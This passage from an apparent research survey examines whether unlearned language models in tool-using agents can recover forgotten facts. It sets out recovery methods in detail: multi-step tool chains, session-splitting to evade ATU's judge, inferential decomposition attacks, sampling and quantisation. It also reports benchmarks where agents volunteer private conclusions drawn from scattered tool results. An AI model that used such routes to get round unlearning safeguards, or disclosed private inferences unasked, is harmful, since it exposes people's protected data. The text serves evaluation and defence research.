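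Suppose a provider has made a model forget Edda Marlow, an invented novelist born in the invented town of Tarnwick. The deployer wants to know her birthplace and has the title of one of her novels.

| Tool | Request | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Library catalogue | Dedication of *The Salt Ledger* | "To Tobias, my twin" |
| Sports archive | Tobias Marlow | Rower. At 17, won the 1978 Northern Cup with the club of the town where he was born |
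| Competition records | Winner of the 1978 Northern Cup | Tarnwick Rowing Club |

Edda Marlow's twin, Tobias, was born in the town whose club won the cup, that club was Tarnwick's, and twins are almost always born in the same place. Together these facts imply that Edda was born in Tarnwick, although no request named her or asked where anyone was born.

The chain also narrows Edda Marlow's year of birth to two possibilities. If Tobias was 17 in 1978, the twins were born in 1960 or 1961. None of the observations contains the year itself, so a filter that searched the tool results for it would find nothing.

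### How ATU would score the chain

Suppose the agent receives the birthplace question and makes all three calls in one run. In Stage 2 training, ATU's judge could find "Tarnwick" in the competition records even if the model left it out of its final answer. The judge might also flag the request about the novel as target-seeking, and perhaps the one about Tobias Marlow because of his surname. The request about the rowing cup doesn't look target-seeking unless the judge connects it to the dedication. But GRPO penalises the whole run, so the update would discourage that request too.

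The model can learn this only if it produces such chains during training. Stage 2 was short, and a model asked about a birthplace will usually just search for it, so the training probably included few such chains, if any.

The deployer can avoid the problem by asking the three questions in separate sessions, keeping notes, and drawing the conclusion without the model. A question about who won a rowing cup would fall under ATU's retain scale, which gives credit for the correct answer, "Tarnwick Rowing Club". The model may refuse the question about the dedication, because it concerns the target's own book. In the other two sessions, the released model has the same weights but no record of the earlier question. Under Chen and colleagues' final-answer rule, none of this would probably count as recovery.

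K-Bench's stricter rule would catch the town's name if the agent made all the calls in one run. But Yu and colleagues look for the secret in one channel at a time, and they say their test doesn't cover piecing it together from fragments in several channels. The twins' year of birth would also go undetected until the agent wrote down the result of the subtraction.

### Trackers in statistical databases

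Designers of statistical databases faced a similar problem in the 1970s. These databases answer questions about groups, such as the total salary of a department, and are meant to keep each person's record secret. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that every total contains traces of the records behind it, so someone who compares enough totals can work out an individual's data.

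One obvious safeguard is to refuse questions about very small groups. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that people can almost always get around it. Their example is a database of 12 university employees that answers questions only about groups of 2 to 10 people. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the database refuses to give the total salary of female computer science professors. But it gives the total for all five women ($90,000) and for the four women who are not computer science professors ($75,000). The difference is Dodd's salary, $15,000.

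The group of four women is a tracker: a permitted group that helps a questioner calculate a refused answer. This tracker only works for Dodd, but Denning and colleagues also found general trackers, which work for every refused group. Let q be a total, C a group too small for the database to answer about, and T any group of moderate size. Then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)

The two groups on the right that include C are large enough for the database to answer queries about them. Together they count the members of C twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. If T is all the men, $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 again gives Dodd's salary of $15,000. Raising the minimum group size far enough makes the database useless for statistics and still doesn't guarantee that the records are safe.

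Checking each question separately fails here for the same reason it fails against a chain split over several sessions. *Secure Databases*, another 1979 paper, rejected the access controls of its time, even those that tracked where each piece of information came from, because they took no account of what a user had already learned.

A database operator does have some defences that ATU's provider lacks, such as logging who asked what or adding noise to the answers.

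### Counting leakage in bits

A chain can leak a fact gradually, and bits are a way of measuring how much has leaked so far. One bit halves the number of candidates. If Edda Marlow could have been born in any of 1,000 equally likely towns and a clue narrows these to 10, the clue has revealed

log₂(1,000 / 10) ≈ 6.6 bits.

Identifying the town among 1,000 candidates takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, so the deployer still needs 3.3 bits. Bits from independent clues add up. A clue that rules out nine towns in ten is worth 3.3 bits, so three independent clues of this kind identify the town, even though each alone would leave 100 candidates. A forget score stays at zero until the town's name appears in an answer.

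Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) built a theory of language-model safety on this idea in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. It extends a 2023 argument by some of them that people can assemble forbidden material from individually acceptable outputs. They distinguish a security adversary, who succeeds if the model produces a forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who succeeds by learning enough to work out the answer. They automated the inferential adversary with a model that splits a question into harmless-looking parts, puts them to the target model, takes notes on the replies, and generates further questions from the notes. It then uses the notes to answer the original question.

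They measure leakage as

p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

where p_before and p_after are the adversary's confidence in the correct answer before and after the questioning. The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same as one from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold, so they multiply it by the final confidence. Narrowing 1,000 towns to 10 then counts as only 0.1 × 6.6 = 0.66 bits, while identifying the town still counts as 10. This is a good measure of what an adversary has gained, but the plain count gives an earlier warning that a chain is getting close.

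Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on the total information leaked over several answers. If no single answer leaks more than ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. That term is zero if, for instance, the same underlying truth determines all the model's answers. With a limit of half a bit per answer, 20 answers could then leak 10 bits, enough to identify one town among 1,000. A defence cannot tighten the per-answer limit as questions accumulate, because an adversary can hide the history by opening a new conversation for each question.

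One defence they analyse returns an empty reply at random, often enough to keep the expected leakage below a limit. If the most revealing answer would leak 2 bits and the limit is half a bit, the model can reply only a quarter of the time. Harmless users who ask the same questions then get a quarter of the benefit. This defence also has to intercept replies before they reach the user, which the provider of downloadable weights can't arrange. In the Marlow chain, most of the information comes from the tools, so limiting the model's answers would not stop a deployer who reads the observations directly.

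### Forgetting a fact but not its premises

The chain would be harder to complete if unlearning had also removed the facts that lead to the target. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning removes such facts, using invented families and no tools. In their example, unlearning removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross but leaves the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who extracts those two facts from the model can deduce the removed one.

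They say that a method deeply unlearns a fact if nobody can deduce it from the remaining facts with a given set of rules. In symbols, a fact k is deeply unlearned if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K is everything the model knew, U is what it has forgotten, R is the set of rules, and Ω is everything that follows from the rest. Their recall measure finds the smallest removals that would achieve this, meaning those from which nothing can be left out, and reports how much of the best-matching one the model has forgotten. If the three facts about the Ross family were all the model knew, one such removal would be the target and the marriage. A model that forgot only the target would then have a recall of 50%. Any recall below 100% means that at least one route to the fact remains.

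Wu and colleagues' dataset has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 people, with 48 rules such as "a husband's child is also the wife's child". They tried gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods on four models with up to 8 billion weights. All four methods could remove a single fact without much damage. When the fact also had to be impossible to deduce from other facts, the methods either left enough facts to deduce it or removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. The methods worked better on larger models, which the researchers attribute to those models' better understanding of how facts are related.

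Real knowledge rarely follows such strict rules. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of guessing a company's chief executive from reports of who attends board meetings and signs decisions. Each clue makes the conclusion more likely without proving it. To find such clues, they use Wikidata to list facts closely connected to the forgotten one, ask the unlearned model whether each is true, and keep those it confirms with enough confidence. A stronger model then judges how well the remaining facts support the forgotten one.

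Wei and colleagues found that unlearning was often much less effective than direct questions suggested once they accounted for related facts, even when the model held those facts with low confidence. For example, a model may answer that Mount Fuji is not a volcano but still retain the facts that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. A strong judge model already has the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano stored, so it could accept weak clues too readily. They compared the judge's verdicts with people's and found close agreement, but people also know that Mount Fuji is a volcano and could share the same bias.

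Deep unlearning is much less useful when the model has tools. A provider could remove the Ross marriage from the weights, but the model could find it again in a family database. To block the Marlow chain, the model would also have to withhold book dedications, rowers' careers or the winners of a cup. If deeply unlearning one fact makes a model lose over a fifth of the unrelated facts in a small invented world, a model that refused to look up anything that might lead to a target would probably lose access to far more.

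### Multi-hop questions

Other tests use multi-hop questions, which take several steps of reasoning to answer. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned single facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books into questions with six logical structures, including chains of facts, elimination of alternatives, and reasoning backwards from a false consequence. They tested six unlearning methods on three models without tools, then tried to recover the suppressed answers in three ways.

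One method was to sample each word at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most probable word. The table shows the percentage of suppressed questions that the models then answered correctly, first for single-hop questions and then for multi-hop ones. The task-vector method trains a model on the forget material and then subtracts the resulting changes from the weights. PALU acts mainly on the first words of an answer, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget material.

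| Unlearning method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4 → 56.3 | 18.0 → 12.1 | 82.6 → 87.5 |
| NPO | 49.2 → 59.1 | 29.8 → 31.7 | 39.0 → 47.0 |
| Task vectors | 32.6 → 44.0 | 15.9 → 22.2 | 32.5 → 37.2 |
| PALU | 4.0 → 5.9 | 51.8 → 61.3 | 30.3 → 47.3 |
| RMU | 73.5 → 76.3 | 32.1 → 35.2 | 33.7 → 42.1 |
| Attention shifting | 78.1 → 66.7 | 96.0 → 87.5 | 90.8 → 90.8 |

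The other two ways were repeating key words from the question and storing the weights at lower precision. Across all three, recovery was higher on multi-hop questions in 40 of 54 comparisons, lower in 12 and equal in 2. Five of the 12 lower results were for attention shifting.

Without a recovery attack, indirect questions had no consistent advantage. Unlearning reduced accuracy less on simple chains than on single-hop questions in ten of the 18 combinations of model and method, and more in the other eight. With other question structures, the difference was sometimes large. For example, NPO cut the Llama model's accuracy by 72% on single-hop questions but by only 27% on questions that required reasoning backwards.

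These results are weaker evidence about the Marlow chain than they seem, because many of the questions ask for a consequence of the forgotten fact, not the fact itself. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, the hidden fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the question asks on which continent he held citizenship. The answer "Europe" only narrows down the country. If Europe has about 45 of the world's 195 countries, the answer gives about 2 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify France. There are also far fewer continents than countries, so a model that samples its answers is more likely to guess the right continent than the right country. This could explain part of the higher recovery on multi-hop questions.

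*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by the direction of inference. Answering a question about Louis Joseph's continent means reasoning forward from the forgotten fact to what follows from it, while the Marlow chain works backward from other facts to the forgotten one. To prevent backward inference, a method has to trace the forgotten fact to its premises and choose which of them to remove.

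### Agents that combine tool results

The closest evidence involving tools is the benchmark in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which K-Bench cites as Agent-Tools-Orchestration. It gives agents ordinary office and personal tasks whose tool results, taken together, reveal something private. In one example, an assistant preparing an expense report for a user's manager finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card identifying the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a search about non-compete clauses. The assistant concludes that the user may be looking for a new job and writes this in the report.

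They built 1,000 synthetic tasks like this. Each task offers six tools with prepared results. No single result supports the private conclusion, but two to five of them together do. The model picks tools from their descriptions, reads the results and writes an answer. The answer counts as a leak if it states or clearly implies the conclusion. The model never needs the conclusion to complete the task.

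Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and leaked the conclusion in 88.6%. The leakage rate rose with the number of results the model had to combine.

| Results to combine | Tasks completed | Conclusion leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.4% |

Leakage stayed high when two of the models received the results one at a time (85.5%, compared with 85.9% in the usual set-up), so it didn't require the models to see all the results at once. People reviewed 30% of the benchmark and agreed with the automatic judge on 90.3% of its decisions about completion and leakage.

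This is good evidence that agents can draw a conclusion from scattered tool results, and that they do so without being asked. It is weaker evidence that a deployer could recover an unlearned fact. The models had not undergone unlearning, nobody was trying to extract the conclusions, and the benchmark's creators had made sure the right fragments were available. Finding such fragments about a real target is probably the hardest part of a chain.

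The attempts to reduce leakage, like ATU, succeeded only partly. Instructions to reveal only what the task required helped a little. Qiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to leave out conclusions that a task didn't need, first on safe answers and then on pairs of safe and flawed ones. This cut leakage from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of 500 tasks, while task completion fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%. Such training would not help when a deployer asks for the conclusion or draws it without the model.

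### Where chains break

A real chain can fail at any link. The library catalogue may not include the dedication, there may be two rowers called Tobias Marlow, or the agent may look up the wrong cup. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.8³ ≈ 51%.

Ten such steps would all succeed only 11% of the time if errors were independent, but they rarely are. Both rowing steps depend on how well the agent finds facts about rowing, so it may succeed at both or fail at both. With an 80% success rate per step, the chance of completing all three steps could range from 40%, if the failures never coincide, to 80%, if they always do.

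A chain is therefore worth trying mainly when a direct search fails. Chen and colleagues' plain instruction to retrieve before answering already recovered a lot of knowledge after ATU, so with a small model, a chain would have to be fairly reliable to be worthwhile. The deployer also needs a starting fact, such as the title of a novel, and has to recognise when the chain has led to the wrong person.

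More capable agents would complete such chains more often. Raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of completing three steps from 51% to 86%. Retrying each failed step once has about the same effect. If the agent notices every failure and the second try is independent of the first, an 80% success rate per try becomes 96% per step and 88% for the chain. Better planning would also help the agent think of looking for a twin or a rowing club. Combining the results already seems to be the easy part, since all six models in Qiao and colleagues' main test leaked between 86% and 91% of the conclusions.

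Greater ability could also make a model better at withholding a conclusion. When Qiao and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning in four of the models, leakage in the final answers fell from 89.4% to 81.4%. But the conclusion appeared in the written reasoning in 82.4% of runs. In 440 of the 4,000 runs, it appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, so a deployer who could read the reasoning would still have it.

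The deployer could also give the planning and the final inference to a capable second model that has unlearned nothing, and use the unlearned model only for harmless lookups. The unlearned model would then contribute so little that the deployer might as well leave it out.

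## Indirect retrieval sources

A deployer may not need a chain of tools to recover a forgotten fact if a single indirect source contains it. An indirect source is one that isn't the obvious place to look up the fact, or one that gives the fact in an unexpected form. The obvious source for the birthplace of Edda Marlow, the invented novelist, would be an encyclopedia entry about her. An indirect source would be a history of Tarnwick that mentions her among the town's natives.

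An indirect source lacks at least one of the cues that ATU probably trains a model to react to, such as the target's name or a passage that answers the question directly.

| Indirect source | Where Marlow's birthplace might appear | Why a trained model might still repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy or translation | A mirror of the encyclopedia, or its Spanish edition | The site or the language differs from those in training |
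| Summary or review | A long review of *The Salt Ledger* | The fact is a passing remark in a text about something else |
| Record about someone or something else | A history of Tarnwick | The question and the page both concern a permitted subject |
| Catalogue data | A "place of birth" field in a library record | The fact is a bare value, like the output of a harmless database |
| Stored memory or search index | The agent's notes on a page that no longer exists | The text arrives as the agent's own notes, not as a search result |
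| Another model used as a tool | A one-word reply, "Tarnwick" | There is no passage to recognise, only an answer to pass on |

These reasons are guesses based on how ATU works, since nobody has tested the model on each kind of source. Some of the sources may also be more familiar to the model than they look. Chen and colleagues built a database of summaries about famous people, and their tools included a Wikidata search, which returns structured records. An exact copy of an encyclopedia page should trigger the same refusal as the original if the model has learned to recognise the passage. Copies are probably more useful for getting past a filter that blocks particular websites.

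Long documents differ more from ATU's tool environment, where the Harry Potter database returned short passages and the program capped the length of the tools' output. The model therefore had little practice with forbidden facts in the middle of long pages. It might repeat such a fact in a summary without treating it as an answer about the target, or it might overlook the fact.

A deployer can recover information about the target from records about other people. Pages about the target's neighbours often mention the target, and ATU rewards the model for helpful answers about those neighbours. If the deployer asks which novelists came from Tarnwick, this reward encourages the model to treat the question as permitted and list Marlow with the others.

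Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their trained model may still leak part of the target when an observation is explicit, ambiguous or unlike those in training. They add that their training may not cover settings such as memory systems and workflows with several agents. A deployer who only wants the fact would get it faster by directly asking another model that knows it, but a developer who connects several models for ordinary reasons could recover the fact by accident.

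### A clue in a film title

The *Lurking Fear* run includes an unplanned test of an indirect source. The film database returned the title *H. P. Lovecraft's the Dunwich Horror and Other Stories*, which contains the correct author's name, but the trained model still answered Ramsey Campbell.

On the same question, the original model's web search returned a much plainer result, a Wikipedia extract describing "The Lurking Fear" as a story by the American writer H. P. Lovecraft, and the model answered correctly. The film title only connects Lovecraft with a different story, so a model relying on it would have had to guess that both collections had the same author.

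ATU may have taught the model to withhold the name even in an unexpected form, or the model may never have connected the title with the question. The model's explanation, that the search "did not directly return this information", fits the second possibility better, but such explanations are weak evidence. Giving the same two film titles to the original model would help to show which is right. If that model also failed to answer "Lovecraft", the run would not be evidence about ATU's resistance to indirect sources.

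### Memories that outlast a request to forget

An agent with long-term memory creates indirect sources as it works. It may save a conversation word for word, extract facts from it, and later compress it into notes. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that stores a user's medical restriction. Deleting the original record does not remove what the agent derived from it, so a later session can still recover the restriction from a summary.

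Xie and colleagues measured how well agents delete such memories when users ask. Their benchmark contains 135 requests to forget a total of 269 facts, and 1,742 test questions. They tested six memory systems with up to three language models, along with Full Context, which has no separate memory and puts the whole conversation into the prompt. The language models had not unlearned anything, so a memory system could only succeed by changing what it stored or retrieved.

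No system fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). That figure makes the systems look worse than they are, because a request passes only if the system correctly answers every related question, and each request has about 15 on average. A system that answered each question correctly 80% of the time would pass about 3.5% of requests if its errors were independent.

The separate scores are still poor. After a request to forget a fact, the best memory system correctly reported it as unavailable, or gave its replacement, 40.6% of the time. Full Context reached 53.6% with one model, but also refused to answer many questions about facts that the user had not asked it to forget.

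Xie and colleagues then tried five kinds of attack, including indirect questions, role-play and yes-or-no guesses. A system got credit for resisting an attack only if the same attack had worked when the user made no request to forget. The highest score was 35.7%, but the remaining 64.3% includes attacks that failed even without a request to forget, so it is not a leak rate. This matters most for systems that recall little. One combination scored 9.4% for resistance but had recalled only 21.9% of the target facts in the first place.

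With GPT-5.6-Luna, the widely used memory system Mem0 recalled 89.7% of the facts when nobody asked it to forget them, and it resisted only 2.4% of the indirect questions. Most of the facts must have remained retrievable.

SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them, so a later request to forget something cannot change an earlier note. The simplest system saves every turn of the conversation, including the request to forget, and cannot delete any of them. The request often repeats the fact the user wants removed, so saving it adds another copy. One user, for example, asks the agent to forget a routine physical examination in December 2024.

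Replacing a fact also leaves traces of the old one. When users asked to replace a preference, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time with the two stronger models. But under attack, no system scored above 30.5% for withholding the old value.

Thirteen of the requests concern conclusions never stated in the conversation. In one, the user wants the agent to forget how long they have lived in their current home. No entry contains this, but the agent can work it out from the address and the date of the move. Xie and colleagues accept either deleting the underlying facts or keeping them and withholding the conclusion. No system scored above 53.1% under attack for any type of request.

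Xie and colleagues point out that thirteen requests are too few for precise comparisons. Their published question about the home also tells the agent to combine where the user lives with when they moved in. If a system lets the resulting conclusion through, that doesn't show that an agent would reach it unprompted.

### Leaks through other facts and photographs

Traces can also remain in records that were never about the deleted fact. In *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this with invented users, each with 20 facts about things such as their job, location and preferences. For 38 of these users, they generated images to go with the facts. One user liked diving in warm tropical water. After Wang and Zhang deleted that fact and its images, the user's other images still included a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline. A model that can read images recovered the preference by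 combining these.

They repeated the test for 300 facts, changing what the model could see. A majority vote of three models decided whether each answer revealed the deleted fact. One of these judges, Claude Sonnet 4, was also the model that recovered 12.0% of the facts from the user's other images.

| What the model could see | Facts recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% |
| Images from unrelated users | 0.3% |
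| The user's other images, after an extra check | 2.0% |
| The user's other images | 12.0% |
| The text of the user's other facts | 18.3% |
| The deleted fact's own images | 48.7% |

The first two rows show that the model was not simply guessing. It recovered nothing without any of the user's data, and one fact in 300 with a stranger's images.

Of the 36 facts that leaked through images, 17 had not leaked through text. Text had leaked 55, so the two sources together revealed 72 facts, or 24% of the total. A second model recovered slightly fewer facts from the same images (9.3%), but some were different, and the two models together recovered 16.0%. A deployer who can try several sources and models should therefore expect to recover more than any single row of the table shows.

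Wang and Zhang also had a model flag any remaining images that seemed related to the deleted fact. Removing these cut leakage from 12.0% to 2.0%, but also discarded 21% of the images the user had wanted to keep. Only one of the six remaining leaks was among the original 36. The other five appeared after the removal, which Wang and Zhang attribute to a reduction in distracting material or to inconsistent judging. The 2.0% is therefore close to the measurement noise.

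A separate text-only test used direct questions about the deleted facts. Systems that had deleted the entries leaked the facts less than 1% of the time, while a system that kept the whole conversation and only told the model to forget leaked them 17.0% of the time. The second setup resembles an unlearned model with a search tool, because the text is still available and only the model's behaviour prevents a leak. But it relied on a prompt instruction rather than training, so the 17.0% is not an estimate for ATU.

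The users and their facts were synthetic, and the percentages would change with a different set of facts. Real stock photographs gave a similar result (10.6%), although these were not one person's either. The web has far more information about a famous novelist than about an invented user with 20 facts, so indirect sources are probably easier to find for the targets in RWKU.

### Delisting a name

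Since 2014, search engines in the European Union have had to suppress information that remains online at its source. That year, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, a case about a man whose name, typed into Google, brought up a 1998 newspaper announcement. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling, a search engine must, on request, remove certain links from the results of a search for a person's name.

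Delisting is much narrower than deletion. The EDPB (2026), the EU's data protection board, explains that delisting removes only the link from results for searches of a person's name and leaves the original content on the internet. For example, if a newspaper article about a flood in Tarnwick named Edda Marlow, and a search engine delisted it for her name, a search for the flood could still return it.

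The scope of delisting is less clear for searches that combine a person's name with other words. The draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) described delisting as applying "as a main rule" to searches for a name. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a technology trade association with an interest in a narrow reading, objected that this was vague and noted that courts in several member states had refused to extend the right to searches with additional terms.

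Delisting can also reveal what it is meant to hide. In principle, an investigator could search for each person named in an old news article. If the article appears for other searches but not for one of the names, that person may have asked for its removal. Google tries to make such requests less visible. According to *Google Spain v. Gonzáles* (2025), a legal article on the ruling, it shows a notice about possible removals on the results for most names, whether or not it has removed anything. An investigator therefore can't infer a removal from the notice, but might still infer one from the missing link.

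Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016), in *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, studied whether outsiders could exploit delisting in this way. They analysed 283 British media pages that Google had delisted, both by hand and with a statistical method that groups texts by topic. They concluded that a third party, such as an activist or a private investigator, could discover many delisted links and work out who had requested the delisting. The study covers only traditional news media, where articles are public and usually name the people involved, so the method may work less well on obscure pages.

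Au and colleagues' search for forgotten questions relies on the same weakness, since an unusual refusal reveals what the provider removed, just as a missing link does. More practically for an agent, a search tool can appear to have nothing on a person even when a differently worded query would find the page.

### From available to recovered

An indirect source leads to recovery only if the fact is in it, the agent finds the fact, and the model repeats it. The probability is the product of three terms:

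P(recovery) = P(available) × P(found, if available) × P(repeated, if found).

The studies of deleted memories and delisted pages bear on the first two terms. They show that removing the obvious record of a fact often leaves other records that can still be retrieved. None of the studies used an unlearned model. Their models were not trained to withhold the facts, so the last term was probably much higher than it would be for a model trained with ATU.

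AUBench covers unlearned models, and most of them revealed more when they had a store of memories, but none had been trained against tools. The only evidence on indirect sources for a model with such training is the run with the film title, which is ambiguous.

TOFU's invented authors would suit a direct test, because the experimenters control every page that mentions them. The experimenters could put an author's birthplace in a profile for one run and in a town history, a catalogue field or an old memory for the others. Testing the original model would show whether it can use the fact in each form. If the original model answers equally well from the profile and the town history, but the ATU model withholds the birthplace only when it comes from the profile, then the training has taught the model to recognise a kind of page rather than the fact.

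## Whether unlearning should and can govern what a model reads

Chen and colleagues count it as a failure when an unlearned model finds a forgotten fact on a web page and repeats it. Under the classical definition of unlearning, the model should behave as if it had never trained on the data. Such a model could still read the fact on the page and repeat it, so the same answer would be correct.

### The model that never saw the data

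Let x be the gillyweed question and o the passage that answers it. Ren and colleagues take a retrained model, with output distribution p*, as their ideal. Since p*(gillyweed | x, o) is high, a perfectly unlearned model would also answer "gillyweed". If ATU teaches the model to withhold the word, it moves the model's behaviour on this input away from p*, which is an error by Ren and colleagues' standard.

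The definition leaves some room for the opposite view. According to Ren and colleagues, it implies that the model should provide as little information about the forget data as possible, while still responding accurately to any input outside the forget set. It is unclear which requirement applies when the model receives a question about the forget data together with a page that answers it.

There is good evidence that a model with no training on a subject can still use text about it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data from which they had filtered out text on a hazardous subject. The models lacked the knowledge but could use it when the prompt supplied it, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that text on the subject no longer produces the internal activations it used to, gave some protection against this.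 Controlling what a model does with supplied text therefore seems to take separate training, with a different goal from imitating a model that never saw the data.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had already argued that unlearning can't prevent this. They use "ununlearning" for bringing removed knowledge back through the prompt. In symbols, if M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the inputs it should have forgotten, an adversary looks for a prompt such that

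M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂).

In their example, a developer makes a model forget what a tiger is. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can restore the missing concept by describing a tiger as a big, striped cat. The developer could also remove "striped", but then the model would get worse at reasoning about zebras. Retraining without any mention of tigers would not help either, because the model would still learn the other concepts.

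Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to keep a model from producing certain content will also need to filter prompts and replies. They offer an argument without experiments and explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy. Their argument supports treating recovery through tools as a failure when the aim is to control what a model can do, but not when the aim is to honour a request to delete training data.

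### Forgetting a fact but still reading it

Some researchers want unlearned models to use the forgotten facts when a document supplies them. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* gives the examples of copyrighted book chapters and a user's own records. A company may have to remove these from a model's weights, but a user can still have a legitimate reason to paste them into a prompt and ask about them.

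The paper tests this on TOFU's fictional authors by asking each forgotten question twice, once alone and once with a passage containing the answer. All six unlearning methods made models worse at using the passage. As a remedy, the paper proposes adding a third term to the training loss, alongside the terms for forgetting and retaining. This term penalises answers that differ from the original model's when the passage is present.

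The table shows the grades, from 0 to 1, that another language model gave the answers before and after this term was added. UNDIAL, the only new method here, trains the model towards adjusted word probabilities instead of just penalising the old answer.

| Model and method | Question alone | Question with passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
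| Gemma-2B, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

The extra term restored nearly all of the models' use of the passage and undid little of the forgetting, although NPO's score on the question alone rose by 0.06 on both models. The passages were easy, since each contained the answer almost word for word. Scores fell when the evidence was surrounded by longer text or contradicted by other passages, but the models with the extra term still did much better than those without it.

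In the first set of scores, models could still use most of what they read after NPO, which fits the high recovery Chen and colleagues found with that method. Gradient ascent reduced Gemma-2B's use of the passage almost to zero, which may help explain why it resisted recovery best in Chen and colleagues' agents, at least on direct questions. But gradient ascent must have damaged their model less, because it still answered questions about neighbouring people well with tools, whereas the Gemma-2B model produced only line breaks in the published example.

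RMU almost completely stopped both models from using the passage, even though it involved no training on tools. When a passage said that the invented author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, the RMU model replied with a string of meaningless syllables. Chen and colleagues did not test RMU in an agent. It might leak very little in that setting, but a developer would soon notice the gibberish. RMU may also be less reliable than these scores suggest, since it leaked the most of the four methods in the prompt attacks by Gupta and colleagues.

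*Digital Metabolism* (2026) has the same goal and examines the model's internals as well as its answers. Its method left a model with 100% accuracy when documents were available and 0% recall without them. Training the model only to use documents left recall at 95%. The paper also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the facts from one of the model's internal layers. The probe's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, roughly chance. The paper acknowledges that the facts could still be in other layers, or in a form that a simple classifier misses.

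These methods and ATU train for opposite behaviours. If a forgotten question about Hina Ameen comes with a page naming Karachi, the extra term encourages the answer "Karachi", while ATU scores that answer −2.0. A provider can't fully satisfy both aims with one model, so it has to decide whether unlearning should stop the model from using a forgotten answer that it reads on a page.

### Duties about training and duties about disclosure

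*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a request to delete training data may have nothing to do with what the model says. If a person objects that a company trained on their data without consent, retraining without the data may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about them from other sources. But if they object to strangers learning their address from an assistant, it hardly matters whether the assistant remembered it or looked it up.

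European law recognises duties of the second kind, including the delisting of search results. But the duty to delist falls on the search engine, which an agent uses as a tool. It isn't obvious that a similar duty would fall on a company that only supplied the language model.

In replying to the objection, Chen and colleagues limit their claim to cases where a requirement covers the target itself and the provider can't ensure that somebody else's tools will respect it. An answer in such a case still discloses the fact, even if it cites a source. They do not claim that every answer with a cited source is a failure of unlearning.

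This is right if such a requirement exists, but their test targets are not very convincing examples. Stephen King's birthplace is on many public websites, and Bogen and colleagues note that some laws exempt publicly available information from deletion duties. Such an exemption is more likely to apply when a fact is easy to find with a web search. A better example would be a private person's address that was leaked once and is still on an obscure page.

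Copyright does not fit the tests neatly either. In the United States, it protects a work's expression but not its facts or ideas, as Bogen and colleagues explain. Details invented for a novel are a harder case than facts about the world, but repeating the single word "gillyweed" takes much less from the book than copying a page would. For the Harry Potter books, Chen and colleagues report only MUSE's score for questions about the content, not its separate measure of verbatim recall, so their results give little evidence of how often an agent would copy out long passages, where the copyright concern is strongest. A licence could also forbid more than copyright law does.

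Their experiments can't show whether citing sources makes a difference, because the agents were instructed to return only a short final answer after using a tool. The forget score would also be the same for "Portland, Maine" with or without a citation.

Lin and colleagues take a stronger position than Chen and colleagues. They want the agent itself to stop seeking the information, and do not consider it enough for a safeguard to block a particular tool call. But they also plan to compare agents with a reference agent built only from retained data, which can conflict with that goal. If the reference agent has access to a page about the target, it will read the page and answer, so an unlearned agent that does the same matches the reference but fails the recovery test. To make the two standards agree, the experimenters would have to remove the page from the reference agent's tools as well.

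They do limit the requirement to a "declared information-access boundary", which specifies which routes to the information count. This is a sensible way to settle much of the dispute. A provider could promise that the model will not recall a fact from its weights, or that an agent with certain tools will not disclose it, and evaluators could test each promise separately. But a deployer who downloads the weights can attach tools outside the boundary.

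### What the deployer can do without the model

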